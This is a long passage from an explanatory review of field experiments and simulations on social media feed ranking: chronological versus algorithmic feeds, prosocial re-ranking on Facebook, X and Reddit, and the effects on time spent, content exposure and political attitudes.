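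Such a trial would need many people. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and about 39,000 for an effect of 0.02 SD. A large platform could recruit that many, but few outside researchers could. Narrower questions may show larger effects, so it would help to ask about regret over recent visits as well as general wellbeing. The trial should also report results for different kinds of users, because a 1% average change could be a 10% change for a tenth of them and nothing for the rest.

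Researchers would also need to survey people who stopped using the platform. In the model, users quit when visits are no longer worth their time, so a survey of only the remaining users could make a harmful feed look satisfying.

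## What happens when algorithmic ranking is switched off

Researchers and platforms have already run simpler trials than the one just proposed. They moved people from a ranked feed to a chronological one, or the other way, and measured what changed.

### How the experiments worked

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, run with Meta during the 2020 US election. A random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed for three months, while the rest kept the default ranked feed. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook. Participants already had ranked feeds, so the experiment measured the effect of removing ranking.

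X lets users choose between a ranked feed, For You, and a chronological one, Following. This allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, to test the effects of switching ranking on and off without the company's help. In summer 2023 they asked US users which feed they normally used, then randomly assigned each of them to one of the two for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for using the assigned feed and completing a second survey. About 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time. The table covers the 4,965 people who finished.

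| Usual feed | Kept it | Switched to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Chronological | 626 | 580 |

Platforms also run such trials on their own users. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) describes a holdout experiment that Twitter started in June 2016. Twitter kept a random 1% of accounts on a chronological feed and compared them with another 4% that had the ranked feed. It assigned new accounts to a group when people opened them, so some accounts in the chronological group had never had a ranked feed.

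Bluesky's open design lets researchers build the feeds themselves. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment by William Brady and colleagues around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to custom feeds, including a chronological one and one ranked by predicted engagement.

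### Time on the platform

People use a platform less when its feed is chronological. Cunningham and colleagues collected these results:

| Trial | Effect of a chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent down 3% after ten days and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent down 20% on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent down 10% on average over three months |
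| Twitter's holdout | 38% fewer posts seen per day |

Since the "chronological" feeds in such trials usually keep some filters, strict time order might have a different effect.

The Instagram figure is probably out of date. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in summer 2021, under pressure from TikTok. Switching off ranking today would therefore change the feed more than it did in 2020. This may partly explain why Adam Mosseri warned of a much larger fall, of up to 50%, although he was talking about engagement rather than time.

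Accounts of Facebook's 2018 test, which turned off nearly all ranking for 0.05% of users, conflict. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes the reporter Alex Kantrowitz, who had seen an internal report on the test. He said these users spent more time scrolling through the feed in search of something interesting, and Facebook earned more because they scrolled past more advertisements. Both accounts could be right if people scrolled the feed for longer but spent less time on the rest of the site. The much longer 2020 experiment found a clear fall in total time.

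Among people who normally used the chronological feed on X, switching to the ranked feed raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. The opposite switch, among people who normally used the ranked feed, lowered it by only 0.06 standard deviations, which was not quite statistically significant.

It is harder to say whether chronological feeds reduce compulsive use, since people may spend less time on them either because they can stop more easily or because the feed is worse. In Facebook's 2018 test, people hid 50% more posts, which suggests that some liked the feed less. An internal Facebook document published by Gizmodo offers some support for the opposite view. In it, an employee wrote that use "immediately drops" wherever Facebook disables ranking, but argued that ranking increases consumption at the expense of people's overall experience.

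Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction and happiness and found no significant effect of switching in either direction. This is evidence against a large short-term gain in well-being. But the participants were about 50 years old on average, while concern about compulsive scrolling focuses on teenagers, and a benefit to the few people who scroll most might not show up in an average.

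### What people see instead

In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by about 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Cunningham (2023) puts the starting shares at only about 3% on Facebook and 1% on Instagram, so the Facebook share rose to roughly 5%. People also saw more political content on both platforms.

With algorithmic ranking switched off, Facebook users saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Hateful and intolerant content fell by almost half, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*.

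Platformer explains that Meta's ranking demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. Putting posts in time order removes those demotions along with the engagement predictions, so the rise in untrustworthy content doesn't mean that predicting engagement favours reliable news. A platform could keep the demotions in a chronological feed by leaving out the worst sources or limiting how many of their posts appear.

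The Bluesky experiment gives a better idea of what engagement predictions do, because the researchers controlled the ranking. The engagement-based feed contained more toxic political content than the chronological one. Moral outrage and political content increased most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. But Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers' formula only approximates what a large company uses.

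A chronological feed can also contain a higher proportion of bad posts and still expose people to fewer of them. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of posts seen that were "marginally abusive", such as insults that break no rule, was about 8% higher in Twitter's chronological holdout than in ranked feeds. But people in the holdout saw 38% fewer posts, so they would see about 67 marginally abusive posts for every 100 seen by people with ranked feeds (0.62 × 1.08 × 100). Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, found the same pattern in data from November 2021, when ranked feeds had a slightly lower rate of such posts but a larger total.

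The same calculation gives a different answer for untrustworthy content on Facebook. If people spent 20% less time there and so saw 20% fewer posts, a 70% higher share of untrustworthy posts would still mean they saw 36% more of them in total (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36). Hateful content would fall by about 60%.

Switching X to time order brings back a lot of news, including some that is less reliable. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, used a browser extension to give 243 people one week with each feed in late 2023. The ranked feed had less news, but its news sources were less extreme, slightly more reliable and less often in line with the user's own politics. Gauthier and colleagues likewise found that posts by news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, while posts by political activists appeared 27% more often and entertainment 21% more often.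 Wang and colleagues assessed only news sources, so their finding of slightly better quality doesn't cover the activist posts that replaced some of the news.

### The emergency measures of 2020

The ranked feed in the 2020 Facebook experiment was unusual because Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud and other inflammatory content. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation.

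Bagchi and colleagues examined a separate set of Meta data on views of news links. They found that untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by around 24% after election day, 3 November, and stayed lower until early March. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so more than half of it took place during this period.

Little is known about most of the measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee investigating the attack on the US Capitol. One demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that they contained hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60% likely to break the rules would lose 60% of its distribution. Another applied to posts with keywords about voter fraud. Facebook withdrew the voter fraud measure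 on 30 November and the hate speech and incitement measure in early December, then restored both after the attack on 6 January. The ranked feed therefore changed at least twice during the experiment.

A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could have affected this comparison. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which means the chronological feed's share was about 70% higher. If the measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the study, then without them the chronological feed's share would still have been higher, but only by about 29%. If they had this effect only from election day onwards, it would have been about 46% higher.

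This calculation may exaggerate the effect of the measures, because something else could have caused part of the 24% fall. It could also understate the effect, because a surge in election rumours may have hidden some of the improvement. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used outside ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them.

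Guess and colleagues stand by their results and, according to Jackson, say they had warned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggests. The paper did acknowledge that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but readers could not tell from this general warning that the ranking had changed during the study. *Science*, which published the experiment, ran an editorial saying that the emergency measures may have affected the experiment's conclusions, as Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports. In a later exchange, *Reply to González-Bailón et al* adds that findings are hard to replicate when researchers depend on a platform's own categories and data.

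The dispute most directly affects the findings about content, but it also affects those about political attitudes. People who kept the ranked feed had a version designed to calm things down, so switching off Facebook's ordinary ranking might have made a bigger difference to how people felt about their political opponents.

### Political attitudes

Despite these changes in content, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation, polarisation over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

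Cunningham argues that many people read too much into this result. The margin of error on affective polarization was about 0.03 SD, and participants answered the questions after six weeks on average. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD over 40 years, or slightly less than 0.03 SD a year. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect as large as a typical year's national increase. Cunningham estimates that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, because they change one person's feed for a short time without changing the feeds of friends and family.

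He still doubts that social media is the main cause. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media arrived, rose fastest in groups that used the internet least, and has not increased consistently in other countries. Cable television and talk radio also spread a lot of partisan material.

The X experiment produced a more surprising result. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD). For attitudes, positive numbers mean a more conservative or pro-Kremlin position.

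| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

About 25% of users who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

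Ranking changed people's views on current events but not which party they supported or how they felt about the other party. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too firm to change in seven weeks. An experiment that measures only affective polarization could therefore miss a political effect.

The content of the ranked feed fits the direction of the shift. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear there than in the chronological feed, compared with about 3% for liberal posts. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 can't be the whole explanation, because Huszár and colleagues found that the ranking already amplified right-wing content before then. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) also found that right-leaning accounts got more exposure in ranked feeds in the months between the purchase and when Twitter was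 renamed X. Another platform's ranking could favour a different side, or neither.

### Why switching off didn't reverse the effect

Switching off ranking on X didn't move people's opinions back, although that might be expected if ranking moves opinions in the first place. A lack of data can't explain this, because the group that switched ranking off was larger than the group that switched it on. The published figures rule out an average shift towards liberal views of more than about 0.03 standard deviations.

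Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people keep following accounts the ranked feed introduced them to. Among participants who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to ranking followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. The largest change was in following conservative activists. Ranking had no significant effect on whether people followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

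These new follows also change the chronological feed. At the end of the study, the researchers collected both feeds from some participants. Among people who had begun on the chronological feed, those who had spent seven weeks with ranking had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had stayed without it. The estimate is rough because only 599 people across all the groups provided their feeds at that stage. Still, it suggests that someone who went back to the chronological feed would keep seeing much of what the algorithm had introduced.

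The same process could explain why the chronological feed had no effect on attitudes in the 2020 experiment. Facebook and Instagram users had built their networks while using ranked feeds, and the chronological feed kept showing them posts from those networks.

But new follows probably explain only part of the persistence. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by only 3.7 percentage points. If those people alone accounted for an average shift of 0.12 SD, each of them would have had to move by more than 3 SD, which is implausible. People who already followed conservative accounts may have added more. People may also keep an opinion they were persuaded of, even if they never see a similar post again.

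Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment that paid people to leave Facebook for a month as further support. Leaving a platform also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. The experiment reported a fall in political polarisation, but Cunningham found that much of the fall came from one question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant, so the experiment adds little support.

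### People who began on the chronological feed

All the evidence on switching ranking on comes from the 24% of participants who already used the chronological feed. X's default feed was ranked, so these participants had chosen to switch. They were slightly older than other participants, more likely to have a college education, and more likely to use X for serious news.

The researchers tried to rule out these differences as an explanation. When they reweighted the two groups to have similar backgrounds, the results stayed much the same. People whose background made them likely to choose the chronological feed also didn't respond differently from others. But people who reject a default may differ in ways a survey doesn't measure. For example, someone who wants control over their feed might look more closely at unfamiliar accounts and so be more likely to follow them.

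This doesn't undermine the comparison within the group, because chance decided who switched. The ranked feed probably did change these people's opinions, but it is unclear whether it would do the same to a typical new user. It is also unclear whether the difference between switching on and switching off comes from the order of events or from the kind of person in each group.

The group was also small, with 580 people switching and 626 staying. The margin of error puts the overall shift between 0.04 and 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be anywhere from a third of the headline figure to nearly double it. Nobody in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again, so the claim that the effect lasts after people return to a chronological feed is inferred from the accounts participants followed and from the group that switched ranking off.

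### Opt-outs for existing users

Many proposed laws would let a platform's existing users turn ranking off. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the algorithm's past influence would remain in the list of accounts these users follow.

Suppose someone follows 100 accounts and found 15 of them through recommendations. If every account posts once a day, those 15 supply 15% of a chronological feed. If those 15 post three times a day and the others still post once, their share rises to about 35%. Turning ranking off could even make them more prominent if the ranked feed had limited how often each author appeared.

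An opt-out could still reduce the time people spend on the platform and change what they see, as it did on Facebook. It is less promising as a way to undo political influence. A platform could make it more effective by listing the accounts a user followed after seeing them in recommendations and offering to unfollow them. None of these experiments tested this.

A chronological feed would affect people opening their first account differently, because it would stop the ranking algorithm from influencing whom they first follow. Friends' reposts, search and lists of suggested accounts would still influence that choice.

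### Finding new things

These experiments also give some idea of how well people find new accounts and products without a ranked feed. In Facebook's 2018 test, removing ranking showed people more unfamiliar material, but not the kind they wanted. Posts from groups filled more of the feed, and people saw twice as many posts from pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on them. Facebook's researcher noted that the company normally demoted such posts heavily because users constantly complained about their quality.

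In a study of Twitter users, people rated the algorithm's posts only slightly higher than chronological ones, so someone who already follows plenty of interesting accounts may lose little when ranking is switched off. Newcomers, whom the study did not examine, are likely to lose more.

Online shopping offers a clearer test, because a shop has no feed of followed accounts to fall back on. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Tianshu Sun and colleagues describe a field experiment they ran at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. The homepage stopped using personal data to choose recommendations for a random group of more than half a million customers. The recommendations became concentrated on fewer products. Clicks and purchases fell sharply, and niche sellers lost the most.

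The homepage still ranked products by algorithm, so the experiment measured the effect of removing personalisation rather than ranking. Sales are also a better guide to what people want from a shop than time spent is to what they want from a social network, although people regret some purchases too. The result is a reason not to apply one rule to every kind of service. Showing everyone the same recommendations may protect privacy but can direct more attention to sellers who are already popular.

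### A trial that would settle more

The most useful new trial would start with people opening their first account. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of four groups:

- a chronological feed from the start
- a ranked feed throughout
- a ranked feed for six months, then a chronological one
- the same switch after six months, plus an offer to unfollow accounts found through recommendations

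If early exposure has a lasting effect, the third group's attitudes should stay closer to those of people who kept the ranked feed than to those of people who never had it. The fourth group would show how much of the effect depends on the accounts people follow. Because starting feeds would be assigned at random, differences in personality could not explain the results.

The platform should keep its usual demotions of misinformation and abuse for half the participants in each group and turn them off for the other half. This would separate the effects of predicting engagement from those of quality filters, which the Facebook experiment combined. The company would also have to publish a dated log of every major ranking change during the trial.

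To study compulsive use, researchers would need phone records of total screen time and late-night use, since people who leave one app may open another. They should also ask participants about regret and include teenagers, with suitable safeguards. To study discovery, they could ask people after a year which accounts they would miss.

Detecting an attitude shift of 0.12 SD would take about 1,100 people in each group, by the standard formula. X may already be able to answer part of the question if it still maintains the holdout that Twitter began in 2016. It could survey users who were placed in the holdout when they opened their accounts and compare them with users who signed up at the same time and had a ranked feed. Neither study would capture how authors and whole networks respond when everybody's feed changes at once.

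## What happens when feeds are re-ranked towards social goals

Switching ranking off had no measurable effect on how people felt about the other political party. But chronological order is a blunt test because it removes the helpful parts of a ranking formula along with the harmful ones. Other researchers have kept ranking but changed what it promotes, using browser extensions that rearrange people's real feeds without the platform's help.

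### Moving hostile posts on X

In the mock-feed experiment by Jia and colleagues, putting anti-democratic posts at the bottom of the feed reduced hostility by about five points on a 100-point scale. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea on people's own X feeds. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title.

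Their extension sent each batch of For You posts to a server, where a language model checked the political ones for the eight attitudes on Jia and colleagues' list. A post that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile. The extension rearranged the feed before showing it.

In summer 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. Their feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the researchers ran two experiments at the same time, each with its own control group. In the first, which had 727 participants, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the second, which had 529, it showed the treatment group additional hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, taken from other participants' feeds.

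The table shows the differences from the control groups. Feelings are on 100-point scales, and all of these differences in feelings were statistically significant.

| Measure | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
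| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Adding a modest number of hostile posts changed feelings about as much as removing nearly all of them. The added posts may have been unusually persuasive because they came from the reader's own side. But the estimates are imprecise, and moving posts down could have increased warmth by anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points.

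Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-point shift to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. They measured it the day after the study, so nobody knows how long it would last, and the effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by then. Most participants (74%) noticed no change in their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

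The participants also saw a lot of politics. The researchers excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, and about one in ten of the posts participants saw before the change was hostile. A less political feed would contain far fewer hostile posts to move.

### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest field test so far. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and covered 9,386 US adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a control group or one of five alternative rankers, which changed their feeds on all three platforms.

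| Ranker | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity, respect and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering, stereotyping and outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with politically surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat |
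| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, up to 15% of the feed |

Academic judges helped choose the last three through a competition. Stray and colleagues chose the first two themselves, and both of these use software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped pay for testing them.

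When someone opened a feed, the extension collected the first few dozen posts and sent their text to a server, which returned a new list within half a second. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them in their original order, so that a slower feed couldn't explain any differences between the groups. Advertisements and pictures without text stayed where they were. The two Jigsaw-based rankers moved posts by an average of about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

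The two differ only in their formulas. Uprank Bridging scores a post by its average on six good qualities. The other ranker subtracts two penalties:

score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

Manipulation here covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for scapegoating, outrage and alienation. Toxicity covers general toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity.

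Suppose the angry political post from the earlier example tells a moving personal story and makes a reasoned argument, so it scores 0.45 for bridging. It also scores 0.6 for manipulation and 0.3 for toxicity. The newspaper's explainer scores 0.35 for bridging, 0.1 for manipulation and 0 for toxicity. Uprank Bridging would put the angry post first. With the penalties, the angry post falls to 0.45 − 0.30 − 0.15 = 0 and the explainer falls to 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30, so the explainer ranks higher.

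### What changed and what didn't

Stray and colleagues planned in advance to combine all five rankers in their main analysis. Together, the rankers reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations (SD). The measure combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends from each. On the 100-point warmth scale, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points.

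Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side and support for political violence did not change significantly. People's reported experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, on an index of whether they had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or that they thought was bad for the world.

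The table shows the results for each ranker, with time in minutes per day. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
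| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic performed best overall. It reduced polarization and increased trust without significantly worsening people's experience. Uprank Bridging alone had no significant effect on polarization, so demoting hostile posts may matter more than promoting kind ones, which would fit Piccardi and colleagues' results. But the difference between the two rankers could be due to chance.

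Add News reduced polarization about as much, but had the worst effect on people's experience. Stray and colleagues suggest this is because news is often depressing. Although the ranker was designed to inform people, it didn't improve their news knowledge. However, the test only asked people to judge whether five recent headlines were true.

The weak result for Diverse Approval is poor evidence of how well bridging works with real votes, because this ranker used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate how useful and interesting an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post. Nobody systematically checked the estimates against real people's opinions.

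### How solid the result is

The effect on polarization is small, but how small it looks depends on the comparison. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 points to two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarization in the United States. Cunningham judged the 2020 Facebook experiment against an estimated rise of slightly less than 0.03 SD a year. By that estimate, a fall of 0.027 SD would offset about one year of the rise.

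The 1.5-point figure is also less certain than the 0.027 SD figure. It is significant only at the 10% level, and its margin of error runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 0.1. It isn't directly comparable with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 points, which measured only warmth towards the other party. In the larger trial, people became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by similar amounts, though neither change was significant by itself. About half of the improvement therefore came from people liking their own side less, which may not satisfy someone who hopes re-ranking will make people like their opponents more.

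Stray and colleagues named ten primary outcomes in advance, and testing that many makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. Their published margins of error imply a p-value of about 0.02 for the combined polarization result, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the rankers had no effect. A strict correction for ten outcomes would require a p-value below 0.005. The decline in user experience, with a p-value of about 0.002, would meet that threshold, but the fall in polarization would not.

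Other evidence makes the fall in polarization more believable. All five rankers moved polarization in the same direction. However, they were all compared with the same control group, so an oddity in that group would affect every comparison. Piccardi and colleagues also found an improvement with a different ranker and different participants.

Combining the rankers' results makes small effects easier to detect and shows whether these expert designs helped overall. But the average is not the effect of any single feed a platform could adopt, so a platform would need a larger trial of each ranker to choose between them.

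Many people dropped out. More than 250,000 started the screening survey, and about 17,000 installed the extension. The 9,386 in the final sample kept it for at least a week, but only 3,739 answered the last survey. People with altered feeds were no more likely to stop answering than those in the control group, so dropout probably didn't distort the comparison much. But people who keep a research extension for months may not react like everyone else.

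The changes also lasted less than the full six months. The two Jigsaw-based rankers started on 6 September, while the other three reached X and Reddit in early October and Facebook on 21 October. By the final survey in January, participants had used the rankers for anywhere from just under three to four and a half months. This is still much longer than the week in Piccardi and colleagues' study.

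The extension worked only on computers. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing there, so some still did most of it on a phone, where their feeds were unchanged. Stray and colleagues reasonably expect a larger effect if a platform also changed its app. But doubling the number of altered posts wouldn't necessarily double the effect.

### Whether social benefit must cost engagement

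If a platform already used the ranking that kept people on it longest, any change to that ranking would reduce the time they spent there, including a change made for the good of society. Economists would say the platform is on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of best available trade-offs, where improving one thing means giving up some of another. A platform that isn't on the frontier can increase both time spent and the benefit to society.

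Stray and colleagues report that their rankers cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. They conclude that a platform can sometimes be changed in ways that are good for both business and society. Four of the five rankers increased time on X, and people given the "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranker also liked, shared and commented more often there.

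These changes are larger than they sound, because participants used each site on a computer for only a few minutes a day. The fall on Facebook is about 7% of their average time there, and the changes on X and Reddit are each about 11%. Facebook approved its demotion of posts that were "bad for the world" only after finding a version that didn't reduce visits, so it would probably reject a change that reduced time on the site by 7%.

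The combined time figures also seem to reflect only two of the five rankers. They match the figures for the two Jigsaw-based rankers to within 0.001 of a minute. This may be because the statistical model compares people at the same stage of the experiment on the same day, and the other three rankers started a month later. In a simple average of all five, time fell by 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and rose by only 0.13 on X. Diverse Approval cut time on X by about 17%.

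It is also unclear whether the increase in time spent and the fall in polarization happened on the same platform. Each participant's feeds changed on every platform they used, so we can't tell from the survey which platform affected their attitudes. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the change, polarization fell by 0.015 SD, which was not significant. X may therefore account for much of the effect, but the difference between this group and the whole sample is too small to be sure.

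Longer visits don't always mean happier users or more revenue. Stray and colleagues didn't measure advertising income, and a platform would also want to know whether people were still coming back after a year.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on likes, shares or time spent on X. But they sized their study to detect changes in feelings, so they could have missed a commercially important loss. People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. If real, that is a fall of about a sixth.

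In their data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A platform might therefore lose less engagement by replacing a furious post about a tax bill with a calm one about the same bill than by replacing it with a recipe.

Together, the two experiments are good evidence that a less hostile feed doesn't always drive people away, but they don't show that platforms can usually reduce hostility without losing use. The effect on use differed between platforms and between rankers, so each company would have to test its own ranker on its own platform.

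### Consensus and accuracy

Feeds can also be re-ranked for social aims other than reducing hostility. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) tested whether ranking can help people agree or be right. They collected their data in 2023 and published the final version in 2026.

They began by asking about 500 Americans to vote on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions that the researchers could later check, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. They then recruited another 1,000 people, asked for their beliefs on each topic, showed them a feed of three posts about it, and asked again. The votes from the first group determined which posts appeared:

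| Ranking | Posts shown |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Most votes, whether up or down |
| Personalised engagement | Most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
| Bridging | Most evenly balanced upvotes from liberals and conservatives |
| Intelligence | Most upvotes from the other side, plus the most "passes" from the reader's own |

The "intelligence" ranking prioritises arguments that the reader's side tends to overlook. It exists because agreement and accuracy can conflict. Suppose half of a group thinks an event is 40% likely, the other half thinks it is 80% likely, and it then happens. The group's average of 60% was 40 points off. If a feed had moved everyone to 40%, the group would have agreed but been 60 points off.

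The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports that personalised engagement ranking produced more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other method, yet people rated its posts as more insightful. Bridging ranking brought liberals and conservatives closer on some topics, and intelligence ranking made factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement-based ranking did. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports that the results varied greatly by topic and that neither alternative was always best.

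If a platform had chosen a feed by asking people whether these posts were insightful, it would have picked the one that misled them most. That is a problem for any ranking based on predicted survey answers, at least on factual questions.

The findings about accuracy are weaker than those about how people rated the posts, because they depend on the outcomes of only three events. A feed that made people more confident that July would be hot would appear to improve accuracy just because July was hot. Burton and colleagues also compared thousands of simulated groups drawn from the roughly 200 people who saw each kind of feed. These comparisons show how groups of such people would differ, but they don't add data from new people or events.

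The bridging rule was also unusual because it rewarded similar levels of approval from both sides, even if those levels were low. A post upvoted by 5% of each side would rank above one upvoted by 70% of liberals and 60% of conservatives. Max-min agreement, which scores a post by its approval in the less favourable group, would rank the second post higher and might have brought people closer together.

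### What trials on individuals miss

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. Suppose a politician has a million followers, 100 of whom are in a trial that demotes insults. The politician won't notice losing some attention from those 100 people. If the platform demoted insults for everyone, the politician could lose much of their audience and would have a strong reason to post fewer insults.

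Stray and colleagues expect such reactions to increase the benefit. Less polarized people also tend to share posts that are less polarizing, so their friends would see fewer polarizing posts. Political parties adapted quickly to Facebook's 2018 change. But people who post attacks might learn to add a few warm phrases to them, or move to a platform that still rewards those attacks.

Re-ranking would also change whom people follow. In the X experiment, people seemed to keep following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. The benefits of a new ranker could therefore grow over the years if people found calmer accounts through it, but attention could become more concentrated if everyone found the same few. A trial that lasts a few months and starts with people's established networks would miss most of these effects.

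### Remedies in a simulated network

Simulations let researchers change the feed for everyone at once. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a social network of 500 simulated users, each run by a language model. They based the users' ages, politics, religion and interests on a large US election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about news stories, reposted other users' posts and decided whom to follow. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from accounts they didn't follow.

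Three familiar problems appeared. About 92% of follows stayed within a political side, the top tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and more partisan users attracted slightly more followers and reposts. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in time order | Attention spread much more evenly, but extreme users gained influence |
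| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention spread somewhat more evenly |
| Show more posts from the other political side | Almost no effect |
| Favour empathetic and reasoned posts | Extreme users lost influence and sides mixed slightly more, but attention became more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little effect on these problems, but people followed and reposted more |
| Hide users' biographies | Little effect |

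Showing posts in chronological order cut the most popular user's follower count from about 203 to 56. Ranking empathetic posts higher reduced the share of follows between users on the same political side only from about 92% to 87%. This ranking used the same family of Jigsaw software as the field trial.

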